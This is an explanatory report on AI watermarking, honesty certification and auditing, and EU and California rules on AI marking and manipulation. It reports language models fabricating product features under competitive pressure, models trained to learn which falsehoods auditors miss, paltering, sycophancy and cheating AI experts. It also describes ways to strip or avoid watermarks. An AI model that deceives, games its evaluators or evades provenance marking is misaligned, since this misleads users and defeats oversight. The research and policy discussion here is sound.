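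In the simplest form of DeepMind's watermarking method, the model draws two candidate words. The key gives each one a 0 or a 1, as unpredictably as a coin toss, and the model chooses the word with the higher number, settling ties at random. The full method runs several rounds with more candidates. When the two words differ, the chosen word has a 1 three times out of four. In text without the watermark, a word has a 1 half the time.

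Over 200 such choices, watermarked text averages 150 ones and unmarked text averages 100. Unmarked text has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching 150. Over ten choices, watermarked text averages 7.5, and unmarked text reaches eight or more about 5% of the time, so a short post can't be judged reliably. Factual passages are also hard to judge. If both candidates after "Newton's *Principia*" are "Mathematica", the contest leaves no trace.

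Some critics argued that watermarking must make writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who helped lead the drafting of the EU's code on marking, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. According to *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026), the drafters discussed the threshold with major providers and set it at 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Many social media posts are shorter than that.

A detected watermark shows that Claude probably had a part in the text. It can't distinguish an article Claude invented from a true one Claude translated or heavily edited. It doesn't identify the user, and Anthropic's key can't detect text from another company's model. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* adds that the text detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists and researchers, so an ordinary reader can't yet use it.

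### What a missing mark means

An unbound speaker can leave the mark out. The program that picks each word adds the text watermark, so someone who self-hosts an open-weight model can run a program that doesn't add it. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2024), Gu and colleagues trained a watermark into the model's parameters instead, but further training on ordinary text weakened it. Signed records are even easier to avoid, because an operator can choose not to sign them.

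A missing mark is weak evidence that a person wrote something. Suppose AI wrote 400 of 1,000 posts, and 200 of those carry a detectable mark. AI then wrote 200 of the 800 unmarked posts, or 25%, compared with 40% of all posts.

The mark is an even weaker guide to honesty. Suppose 40 of the AI posts are deceptive and 35 of them are unmarked, because deceivers prefer models that don't mark their output. Then 2.5% of the marked posts are deceptive, compared with at least 4.4% of the unmarked ones (more if any of the human authors are lying). A reader who treats the AI mark as a warning will be more suspicious of the safer group. These numbers are invented, but the problem will arise wherever bound speakers mark their output and unbound speakers mostly don't.

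Watermarks are more useful against operators who rent access to a model than against those who run their own. The French agency LKM published thousands of articles written with Claude under invented bylines. If an operator did this with a watermarked model, an investigator with access to the detector could find that the supposed reporters' articles were machine-written. The operator could avoid detection by having a local model rewrite everything, but this would reduce the quality somewhat.

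### Marking laws in the EU and California

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026 for systems new to the market, and the grace period for older ones ended on December 2 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Violations can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

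Article 50 also requires those who use such systems to disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This exemption is sensible for real newspapers, but a fake newspaper could also claim it by naming an editor.

A voluntary code of practice describes how companies can comply. The European Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI are not on its list, but the law still applies to them if they offer their systems in the EU.

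Anthropic is applying its text watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. It has also added the watermark to many older models, though in six of them the watermark may be unreliable when a customer changes certain sampling settings. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* reports that the company extended its marking to text in the EU on October 5, after starting with images and audio.

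California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. As amended in 2025, it requires AI providers with more than a million monthly users to embed hidden disclosures in their output and offer a free detection tool, starting on August 2, 2026. From January 2027, large platforms must show users any provenance data they find and must not knowingly remove it, which addresses the failure in the *Washington Post*'s test. The act will also bar sites that host models for download from knowingly offering systems that don't add the disclosures. This is one of the few marking rules aimed at open-weight models, but it can't affect copies people have already downloaded.

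### What labels do to an audience

Even a mark that survives may not change how people respond. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some saw a label crediting an expert AI, some saw one crediting a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. The arguments moved people by 9.7 points on average. Almost 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how much the argument persuaded people, how accurate they thought it was, or how willing they were to share it.

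By contrast, in a 2024 experiment with nearly 5,000 people in the US and UK, Altay and Gilardi found that labeling headlines as AI-generated made people see them as less accurate and less worth sharing. Labeling them false had about three times the effect. The two studies may differ because readers can consider the reasons in an argument but have little to judge a headline by except its source.

In Altay and Gilardi's study, the label reduced belief in true headlines as well as false ones, and in headlines that people had written. An honest news site that discloses AI's help with an accurate story may therefore lose credibility to a rival that hides its use of AI.

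Labels can also affect how people treat unlabeled items. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) called this the implied truth effect, in a paper of that name about warnings on false news. In one of their experiments, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. Without any warnings, people would consider sharing about 30% of the false headlines. When some false headlines carried a warning, people would consider sharing 16% of those and 36% of the other false headlines. They seem to have assumed that someone had checked the unlabeled headlines and found nothing wrong.

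Adding "true" labels to accurate headlines removed the effect, since readers then took a missing label to mean that nobody had checked. The provenance equivalent would be to sign genuine photographs as well as AI images, which C2PA already allows. But Pennycook and colleagues tested warnings about falsehood, not about AI, so it is uncertain how large any similar effect would be for unlabeled AI content. In response to Indicator's audit, the computational social scientist Maurice Jakesch warned that incomplete labeling "may have unexpected consequences on online trust". Instagram would be a good place to study those consequences, since it missed six of every seven AI images in that audit.

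### When a certificate separates honest speakers from imitators

A label that certified a speaker's honesty would give audiences more information than one that names the tool. The case for it begins with George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"*. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only what an average car is worth. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they stop selling, and the average quality of the cars still for sale falls.

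Honest AI advisers could be driven out of the market if users can't tell them from unbound ones. Suppose users would pay $10 a month for an honest adviser and $2 for an unbound one, and honest advice costs $7 to provide because someone has to check the facts. If half the advisers are honest, users who can't tell which is which will pay at most $6, so the honest ones lose money and leave, and only the unbound ones remain. Honest advisers can stay in business only if they make up at least 62.5% of the market, which brings the average value to $7.

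Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) describes how employers can use degrees to judge ability, which they can't observe directly. Even if studying teaches nothing useful, a degree separates able applicants from the others as long as the able ones need less effort to earn it. A certificate doesn't separate applicants if it is equally hard for everyone to get.

An honesty certificate can cost imitators more by punishing violations. It separates the two kinds of speaker if

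F + eP ≤ B < F + dP

where B is what a speaker gains from the certificate, F is the cost of getting it, P is the penalty for a violation, e is the chance of wrongly punishing an honest speaker, and d is the chance of catching an imitator. The left side says that the certificate is worth having for an honest speaker, and the right side that it isn't for an imitator.

With a gain of $100,000, a fee of $20,000 and a penalty of $500,000, an auditor who wrongly punishes 2% of honest speakers and catches 20% of imitators passes the test. The certificate costs honest speakers $30,000 on average and imitators $120,000, which is more than the gain. The auditor has to catch more than 16% of imitators to deter them. At 10%, their average cost is only $70,000, so they will buy certificates too.

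An imitator may also gain more than an honest speaker, because it can exploit the extra trust. If the certificate is worth $150,000 to imitators, the auditor has to catch more than 26% of them. Auditing therefore has to improve as audiences trust the certificate more. The penalty must also be collectible, which is doubtful when the speaker is an anonymous website, so an auditor could ask for a deposit in advance.

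### The scheme in *Truthful AI*

*Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) proposes two kinds of institution for auditing the truthfulness of AI systems. Certifiers would test a system before people use it, and adjudicators would examine particular statements afterward, for example when someone complains. If a system broke the standard, its developer could face a penalty or lose certification.

The standard is to avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. Proving negligence requires only the statement and the evidence available to the system, whereas proving that a machine lied would require evidence of what it believed and intended. If a chatbot tells a pregnant woman that a drug is safe when every standard reference warns against it, it violates the standard whether it was deceiving her or had just failed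 to check.

The standard also allows for ignorance. When a topic has little reliable coverage, a chatbot can say it found only a claim by Russia's Defense Ministry without telling a negligent falsehood. If it reports the claim as fact, it probably has told one.

An adjudicator still has to decide what is false and can make mistakes. *Truthfulness standards and credibility*, a response to the proposal, argues that any such standard really requires an AI to seem credible to the evaluators, and that the easiest way to do so may not be to tell the truth. This is a serious problem if developers train their models against the evaluators' tests. A developer could learn which falsehoods the auditors usually miss, much as El and Zou's models learned which pitches customers liked. Auditors can make this harder by keeping some tests secret and sampling real conversations.

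### A penalty based on complaints

Another approach relies on complaints instead of judging truth. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, using a simulated online market where language models wrote product listings from real brand catalogs. Each model saw its rivals' listings and some of the product's true features. Under competitive pressure, the four models invented 63 to 80% of the features they added, despite a standing instruction to be honest. When the same models acted as buyers, they preferred padded listings to honest ones at least 80% of the time.

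The platform in the simulation never learns which features are real. It sees only complaints, some from misled buyers and some from satisfied buyers who complain by mistake. After each round it lowers a seller's reputation by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

Here D is the seller's complaint rate, r is its current reputation from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. The threshold τ was about 7.5%, so a seller with complaints from 6% of buyers is not penalized, and one at 17.5% is penalized for the ten points above the threshold. The term λ, about 3.6, makes the penalty 4.6 times as heavy for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with none. Buyers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully, so each lie produces fewer complaints.

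Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule. They lost 9% under a flat penalty and 4% under three standard reputation formulas, because those rules penalized them for mistaken complaints. The new rule also gave the best combined results for buyers and honest sellers.

But losing sales barely changed how often the models lied. Yang and colleagues had to add a short note after any round in which a seller's score fell. The note reminded the model to watch its reputation and reconsider what might have hurt it, but did not mention honesty. When the note stayed in the model's memory, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open-weight models and by 17 and 34 for the two closed ones. A general reminder to reflect had almost no effect, and explaining the reputation rule in every round still left about half of the added features false.

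The penalty can therefore protect buyers by reducing a liar's sales, but making the liar honest may require its owner's cooperation. The owner of an unbound speaker has no reason to add the note unless they lose more from reduced sales than they gain from the lies.

The rule also stops working when misled buyers are barely more likely to complain than satisfied ones. That is probably the case in public debate, so reputation penalties seem much better suited to shops than to political speakers. A buyer eventually finds out that a jacket isn't waterproof, but people who talked to a persuasive AI about politics could barely tell how much of what it said was false. They might instead complain about claims they dislike, and an organized group could file complaints against an honest opponent.

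### Publishing what an AI is told to want

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tested a more direct signal by telling customers what goal an expert had given its AI. The experiments used a market for credence goods, such as car repairs or medical advice, where customers can't judge what they need even after buying it.

In each round, four experts competed for four customers. Each customer had a big or a small problem with equal probability and earned 10 points if an expert solved it. An expensive treatment cost the expert 6 points and solved either problem. A cheap one cost 2 points and solved only the small problem. Customers could also stay away and keep 1.6 points.

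Without any rules, a selfish expert always uses the cheap treatment. It works half the time, so it creates 5 points of value on average at a cost of 2, a net gain of 3. An honest expert always picks the right treatment, which creates 10 points at an average cost of 4, a net gain of 6. Customers, however, have no way to tell which experts are honest.

Selfish AI experts did badly when they were not liable for failed treatments. They set aggressive prices and intended to cheat. When AI models also played the customers, no transactions took place. Human customers were less willing to approach AI experts than human experts.

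The results improved when human experts could hand their decisions to an AI and choose its goal. A large share chose to maximize the combined gain of expert and customer, though selfish goals were also popular. When customers could see these goals, experts with a cooperative AI outcompeted those with a selfish AI and those who decided for themselves. Markets became very efficient even without liability. These improvements disappeared when the goals were hidden from customers.

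The experiment is encouraging for speakers bound by non-manipulation norms, because customers chose an honest AI when they could identify one. Developers can publish an AI's instructions, while people have no comparable way to prove their good intentions. The disclosure worked partly because the experimenter guaranteed that it was true. In a real market, a selfish expert could publish a generous goal and give the AI a different one, and Erlei suggests that regulation may be needed to make such statements credible.

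### Forgeries, lenient auditors and true statements that mislead

Anyone can copy a badge onto a website, so an honesty certificate needs a signature that software can check. C2PA's standard would allow this, since it lets others define and sign their own statements. A forger would then have to steal a key or invent an auditor. Inventing an auditor is easier, and CopyCop has already created a fictitious fact-checking organization. Someone has to decide which auditors belong on the trust list, and a reader who doesn't know the list may believe any official-looking name.

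A genuine certificate can also cover the wrong thing. An auditor may test a model that the company later retrains, or one that an app gives hidden instructions. A certificate for GPT-4, for instance, wouldn't have covered the manipulative goodbyes that researchers wrote into a companion app built on it. An auditor would have to certify the whole product and check it again after updates.

If developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors can win business by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did with mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. If governments appoint the auditors, the danger is political. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture the evaluators and use truthfulness standards for censorship and propaganda. For example, a government that controls the press could require every certified chatbot to agree with it.

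Commenters in an online discussion of *Truthful AI* considered letting people choose among competing evaluators. This would limit the damage one captured evaluator could do, but one commenter worried that it would split the internet into groups with separate versions of the truth. Choice also recreates Akerlof's problem among the evaluators themselves, because most people can't tell a strict evaluator from a lenient one.

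Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, is the hardest abuse to catch. A certified speaker could pass every fact-check while selecting its facts to mislead, as GPT-4o probably did when it had to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate claims. Evans and colleagues recognize that true statements can mislead, and a standard that forbids only falsehood would allow paltering. An auditor could test for it by asking people what they believe after talking to the AI, then showing them the strongest evidence it left out. If many change their minds, the AI has probably misled them. This would take far more work than checking sentences, and the auditor would still have to decide which omissions matter.

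### Whether audiences would choose the certified speaker

Erlei's customers had money at stake, and they could see directly from the disclosed goal how the expert would treat them. A voter gains almost nothing personally from an accurate view of a housing policy, and may prefer a speaker who agrees with them, as participants in the conspiracy experiments seemed to. People who never learn the right answers also have little reason to value a certificate, because they can't tell that a certified adviser serves them better.

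Organizations that choose an AI on behalf of many people have stronger reasons to care about certificates. A hospital that gives patients a chatbot may be held responsible for the chatbot's mistakes, and it has the resources to study what a certificate covers. Schools, insurers and app stores could also demand certificates, and their users would benefit without looking at the badge. But these demands wouldn't put pressure on someone who posts propaganda from a private server and doesn't need these organizations as customers.

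## The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

A law can bind speakers who would never apply for an honesty certificate. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2, 2025, whatever the company behind it has promised. The ban applies to Anthropic and OpenAI, and equally to Google, whose Gemini 3 Pro usually agreed to argue for extreme harms in FAR.AI's tests. But it covers only manipulation that is likely to do someone significant harm, which leaves out most attempts to shift public opinion.

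### Four conditions

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort someone's behavior materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that the person decides something they otherwise wouldn't have.
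4. This causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A plausible causal link must also connect the technique to the decision and the decision to the harm. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

The chatbot in the earlier example gets a customer who is short of money to upgrade by dwelling on a discount that ends tonight. This exploits the fear of missing out, and the customer may buy something they would otherwise have declined. But the price of a subscription is not significant harm, so the ban doesn't apply. If the chatbot used the same pressure to sell a fraudulent investment that cost the customer their savings, it would probably meet all four conditions. Anthropic's rules forbid Claude to use that pressure in either case.

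### Techniques that nobody designed

The Commission's first draft of the law covered only subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too quickly to notice. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques. This was a big change, because few of the methods that chatbots and feeds use are subliminal. The ban can also apply when people notice the pressure but can't resist it.

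The ban does not require anyone to intend the manipulation. The European Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because people rate them well during training. Williams and colleagues produced this behavior in simulation, and OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o may have been a mild case.

The Commission does not treat incidental manipulative behavior as a violation if the provider has taken suitable precautions. It generally excludes hallucinations too, if the company has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as elections. The ban would therefore usually not cover a chatbot that repeats a claim from the Pravda network without being designed to deceive.

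Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, is a better candidate. The Court of Justice has held that, under EU consumer law, accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a distorting way, and the Commission treats that law as a guide to the AI Act. A sales chatbot that made only true statements could therefore still be using a deceptive technique.

### Small shifts across many people

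The harm condition excludes most political manipulation. The European Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm as the main types. An authority deciding whether harm is significant should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

The Commission accepts that individual harms can combine with broader harm to society, and that the number of people affected matters, but it insists that the effects on individuals must always be material and significant. A large number of tiny effects therefore doesn't seem to be enough. For example, a chatbot with a million users in one country could slant its answers before an election and move 2% of its users to another party. Those 20,000 votes could decide a close race, but none of the voters would have lost money or become ill.

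Critics can reasonably object that the Act's high threshold misses the main danger of AI persuasion, which is that one system can slightly nudge millions of people. The Commission says authorities should read the Act's prohibitions narrowly, because violations interfere the most with other people's freedoms and bring the highest fines. Without a high threshold, a regulator could fine a company because its chatbot had moved opinion by two points, and governments would be tempted to use that power against opponents.

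The third condition raises a similar difficulty. The Commission says manipulation can impair how people form opinions and beliefs, but the article still requires a decision. Someone who comes to believe a false story about vaccines has not yet decided anything. If they then refuse a vaccine and fall seriously ill, the case for applying the ban is much stronger.

### Lawful persuasion and proof

The ban doesn't apply to lawful persuasion, which the European Commission describes as open about the system's aims, accurate, and respectful of a person's freedom to choose. The Commission adds that persuasion aligns the interests of both sides. Much ordinary campaigning would not fit that description. For example, a candidate might use a chatbot to argue for a tax cut to win votes, and the voters may be worse off for giving them. A cautious company might respond by having its models avoid politics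 altogether.

The usual reply is that failing to meet the description isn't an offense, because an authority would still have to show an appreciably impaired decision and significant harm. Under the Act's recitals, lawful advertising is also not in itself manipulative. The threshold lets small political shifts through, but it also protects honest campaigners, so lowering it to catch more manipulation would put more legitimate persuasion at risk.

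The Commission says authorities don't need to prove what a person would have decided without the AI. This addresses another common worry, since such proof is rarely possible. Authorities only need to show that the technique is capable of distorting the behavior of an average member of the targeted group, and they can rely on scientific evidence to do so. If the manipulation is tailored to one person, they can consider its effect on that person instead.

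Randomized experiments like the ones on companion apps' goodbyes could provide such evidence. They are good at showing that a tactic changes behavior, but they rarely last long enough to show significant harm. An authority would probably need the company's conversation logs to show that harm.

### Open-weight models on private computers

The Act exempts much open-source AI, but not from this ban. Anyone who offers a harmfully manipulative app in the EU is liable even if the app is free and its code is public.

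The ban is harder to apply to a developer that only publishes a model's parameters. Article 5 covers AI systems, and the Act treats a model as a component of a system. The European Commission expects providers of general-purpose systems to guard against foreseeable misuse, but only with feasible and proportionate measures. Once somebody has downloaded the parameters and trained the safeguards away, the original developer can do very little.

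The Act does not impose a deployer's duties on people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activity. This exemption does not cover a consultant who earns regular income from running a persuasion bot, because that is professional activity. The Commission says that criminal activity is never purely personal either. An unpaid volunteer who runs 50 fake accounts for a political party is a borderline case. The Court of Justice has refused to apply a similar exemption in data protection law to people who publish to an unlimited audience, so the volunteer might well have a deployer's duties.

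In practice the authority would have to find the volunteer first, without any provider's records to help.

### Foreign states

The Act covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output. This rule appears to cover CopyCop, a network that John Mark Dougan runs from Russia and that set up 94 sites aimed at Germany in 2025.

The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whatever type of organization uses it. The European Commission says this can include private operators working for an EU government. An EU country's intelligence service could therefore run a manipulative chatbot without breaching the Act, though other laws might forbid it. Russian military intelligence might try to claim the same exclusion for CopyCop, but it is unclear whether the claim would succeed, because the Commission discusses the exclusion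 mainly in terms of EU members' security.

Even if the ban applied to Russian military intelligence, it would hardly matter, because an EU authority couldn't collect the fine. The ban's harm condition is also an obstacle, since a false story about a French energy company may mislead thousands of readers without significantly harming any of them.

The ban is more useful against the companies that such operations depend on. The Commission expects providers to exclude prohibited uses in their terms and to act when they learn of one, which gives a hosted model's developer a legal reason to do what Anthropic and OpenAI already do voluntarily. Authorities can also enforce the ban against commercial operators inside the EU. A French authority could investigate the LKM Company, a French agency that used Claude to write for about 70 fake news sites, but would still need to show that the articles were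 likely to cause significant harm.

### Companion apps

Two of the European Commission's examples concern companion apps. One uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, encourages addiction-like behavior and may contribute to suicidal behavior. The Commission treats this as the kind of harm the ban covers. The other, which is allowed, is designed to seem human and gets people to use it more, but doesn't otherwise manipulate them in ways likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency.

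Most goodbye tactics fall between these examples. Even the most effective line in the Jessie experiments kept people chatting for less than an extra minute and a half on average, which is not significant harm. But the Commission says psychological harm can build up over time. An app that uses such tactics every night on someone who is already losing sleep and avoiding friends would be much more likely to fall under the ban.

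Companies are not responsible for harm from outside factors that they couldn't reasonably foresee or control, such as a crisis in the user's personal life. People who become dependent on an AI companion often have other troubles, so companies will probably blame those in their defense.

Children get more protection. Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and doesn't require proof that the system impaired an informed decision. The Commission's examples include an AI that fosters unhealthy attachment in children and manipulates how long they spend with it. The ban still requires significant harm, but the Commission says a risk acceptable for adults is often unacceptable for children. Loneliness does not count as a specific social situation, so a lonely adult has to rely on Article 5(1)(a). The newer companion-chatbot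 laws in New York and California specify particular features or duties, which makes a breach easier to prove.

### Feeds and the Digital Services Act

A feed that learns what to show people is also an AI system, and Article 5 is not limited to systems that write text. The European Commission says that dark patterns (designs that trick or pressure people into actions they don't intend) can break the ban if they are likely to cause significant harm. A feed that drove teenagers into compulsive use might break it. The political effects that Gauthier and colleagues measured on X, such as more concern about crime or less fondness for Volodymyr Zelensky, probably aren't the kind of harm the ban requires.

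The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is better suited to social media feeds than the ban on manipulative AI. It requires very large platforms to look for risks in their own design, including how they rank posts, even if no one has shown that a particular person was harmed.

| | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Providers and users of AI systems, with exceptions | Online platforms and search engines, with extra duties above 45 million monthly EU users |
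| Condition | Manipulation likely to cause significant harm | For the extra duties, the service's size |
| Elections and public debate | Relevant only if someone also suffers significant harm | Among the risks that the largest services must assess |
| Main duty | Don't offer or use the system | Assess and reduce risks, explain the ranking, offer a feed without profiling |
| Maximum fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 6% of worldwide turnover |

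The DSA can therefore address a small shift across millions of people, at least in principle. But each platform makes the first assessment of its own risks, and the meaning of "reduce" is very much open to dispute. The Commission has had more success with specific rules. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for selling the blue checkmark that users took to mean an account was verified.

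The DSA also does little about a private conversation with a chatbot that isn't part of a platform, or about a model running on someone's laptop. A separate EU regulation on political advertising fills another part of the gap by requiring explicit consent before anyone uses personal data to target online political ads, and by banning profiling based on sensitive data such as religion. No one has to prove harm, but the rules cover only advertising and related services.

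### Authorities, fines and the 2026 changes

The ban had been in effect for 18 months before public enforcement began. The Commission and national authorities started enforcing it on August 2, 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). As of early December, no authority appears to have announced a fine for manipulation under Article 5(1)(a).

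National market surveillance authorities handle most cases, and anyone who believes a company has broken the Act can complain to them. If a case crosses borders, the authority must inform the Commission and the other countries, and the Commission can decide whether the practice is prohibited.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, moved some of the most important cases to the Commission. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for two groups of AI systems. The first is systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The second is AI that a very large platform or search engine is built on or includes, such as a feed's ranking system or Meta's AI characters on Instagram. A companion app that runs on a model rented from another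 company generally remains under a national authority.

One advantage of this is that Ireland, a small country where Meta and Google have their European headquarters, no longer has to take the lead against them. The Commission also gained powers to inspect companies, accept binding commitments and impose repeated penalties until a company complies. But it has few people for the job. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of the unit that evaluates models at 36.

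Investigations may also be slow, and a manipulative app could launch and shut down before one ends. Under draft rules that the Commission published in October, it would have five years to impose a fine, and any of six kinds of investigative step would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

A fine of up to 7% of worldwide turnover is a serious threat to companies with large European businesses, but it means little to a poorly paid operator in Russia like Dougan or to someone the authorities never identify.

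The Omnibus left the manipulation ban's wording alone but added new bans on AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The new bans took effect on December 2, 2026, and Jarovsky reports that they carry the same maximum fine as the manipulation ban. Neither requires an authority to prove significant harm or an impaired decision. Legislators can evidently write a simpler rule when they agree on exactly which output to prohibit, which is much harder for manipulation.

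### The code for general-purpose models

The AI Act also regulates the models that chatbots run on. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. The code's safety and security chapter lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. The others are cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

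The code's definition fits the problem of public debate much better than Article 5 does. It covers the strategic distortion of beliefs as well as behavior, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions, and it doesn't require that any individual suffer significant harm. Signatories have to test their models, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, add safeguards and report to the AI Office. But they choose the acceptable level of risk themselves, so a company that is relaxed about persuasion could set it high.

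By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers manipulation. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed either.

A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Open-weight models aren't exempt from the systemic-risk rules.

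Small models mostly escape these rules because the Act presumes a systemic risk only when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Llama 3.1 8B, which Hackenburg and colleagues made as persuasive as GPT-4o, has eight billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). By the common estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, its training took roughly 7 × 10²³ operations, a fourteenth of the threshold. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, but it would need a reason to pick out one small model among thousands.
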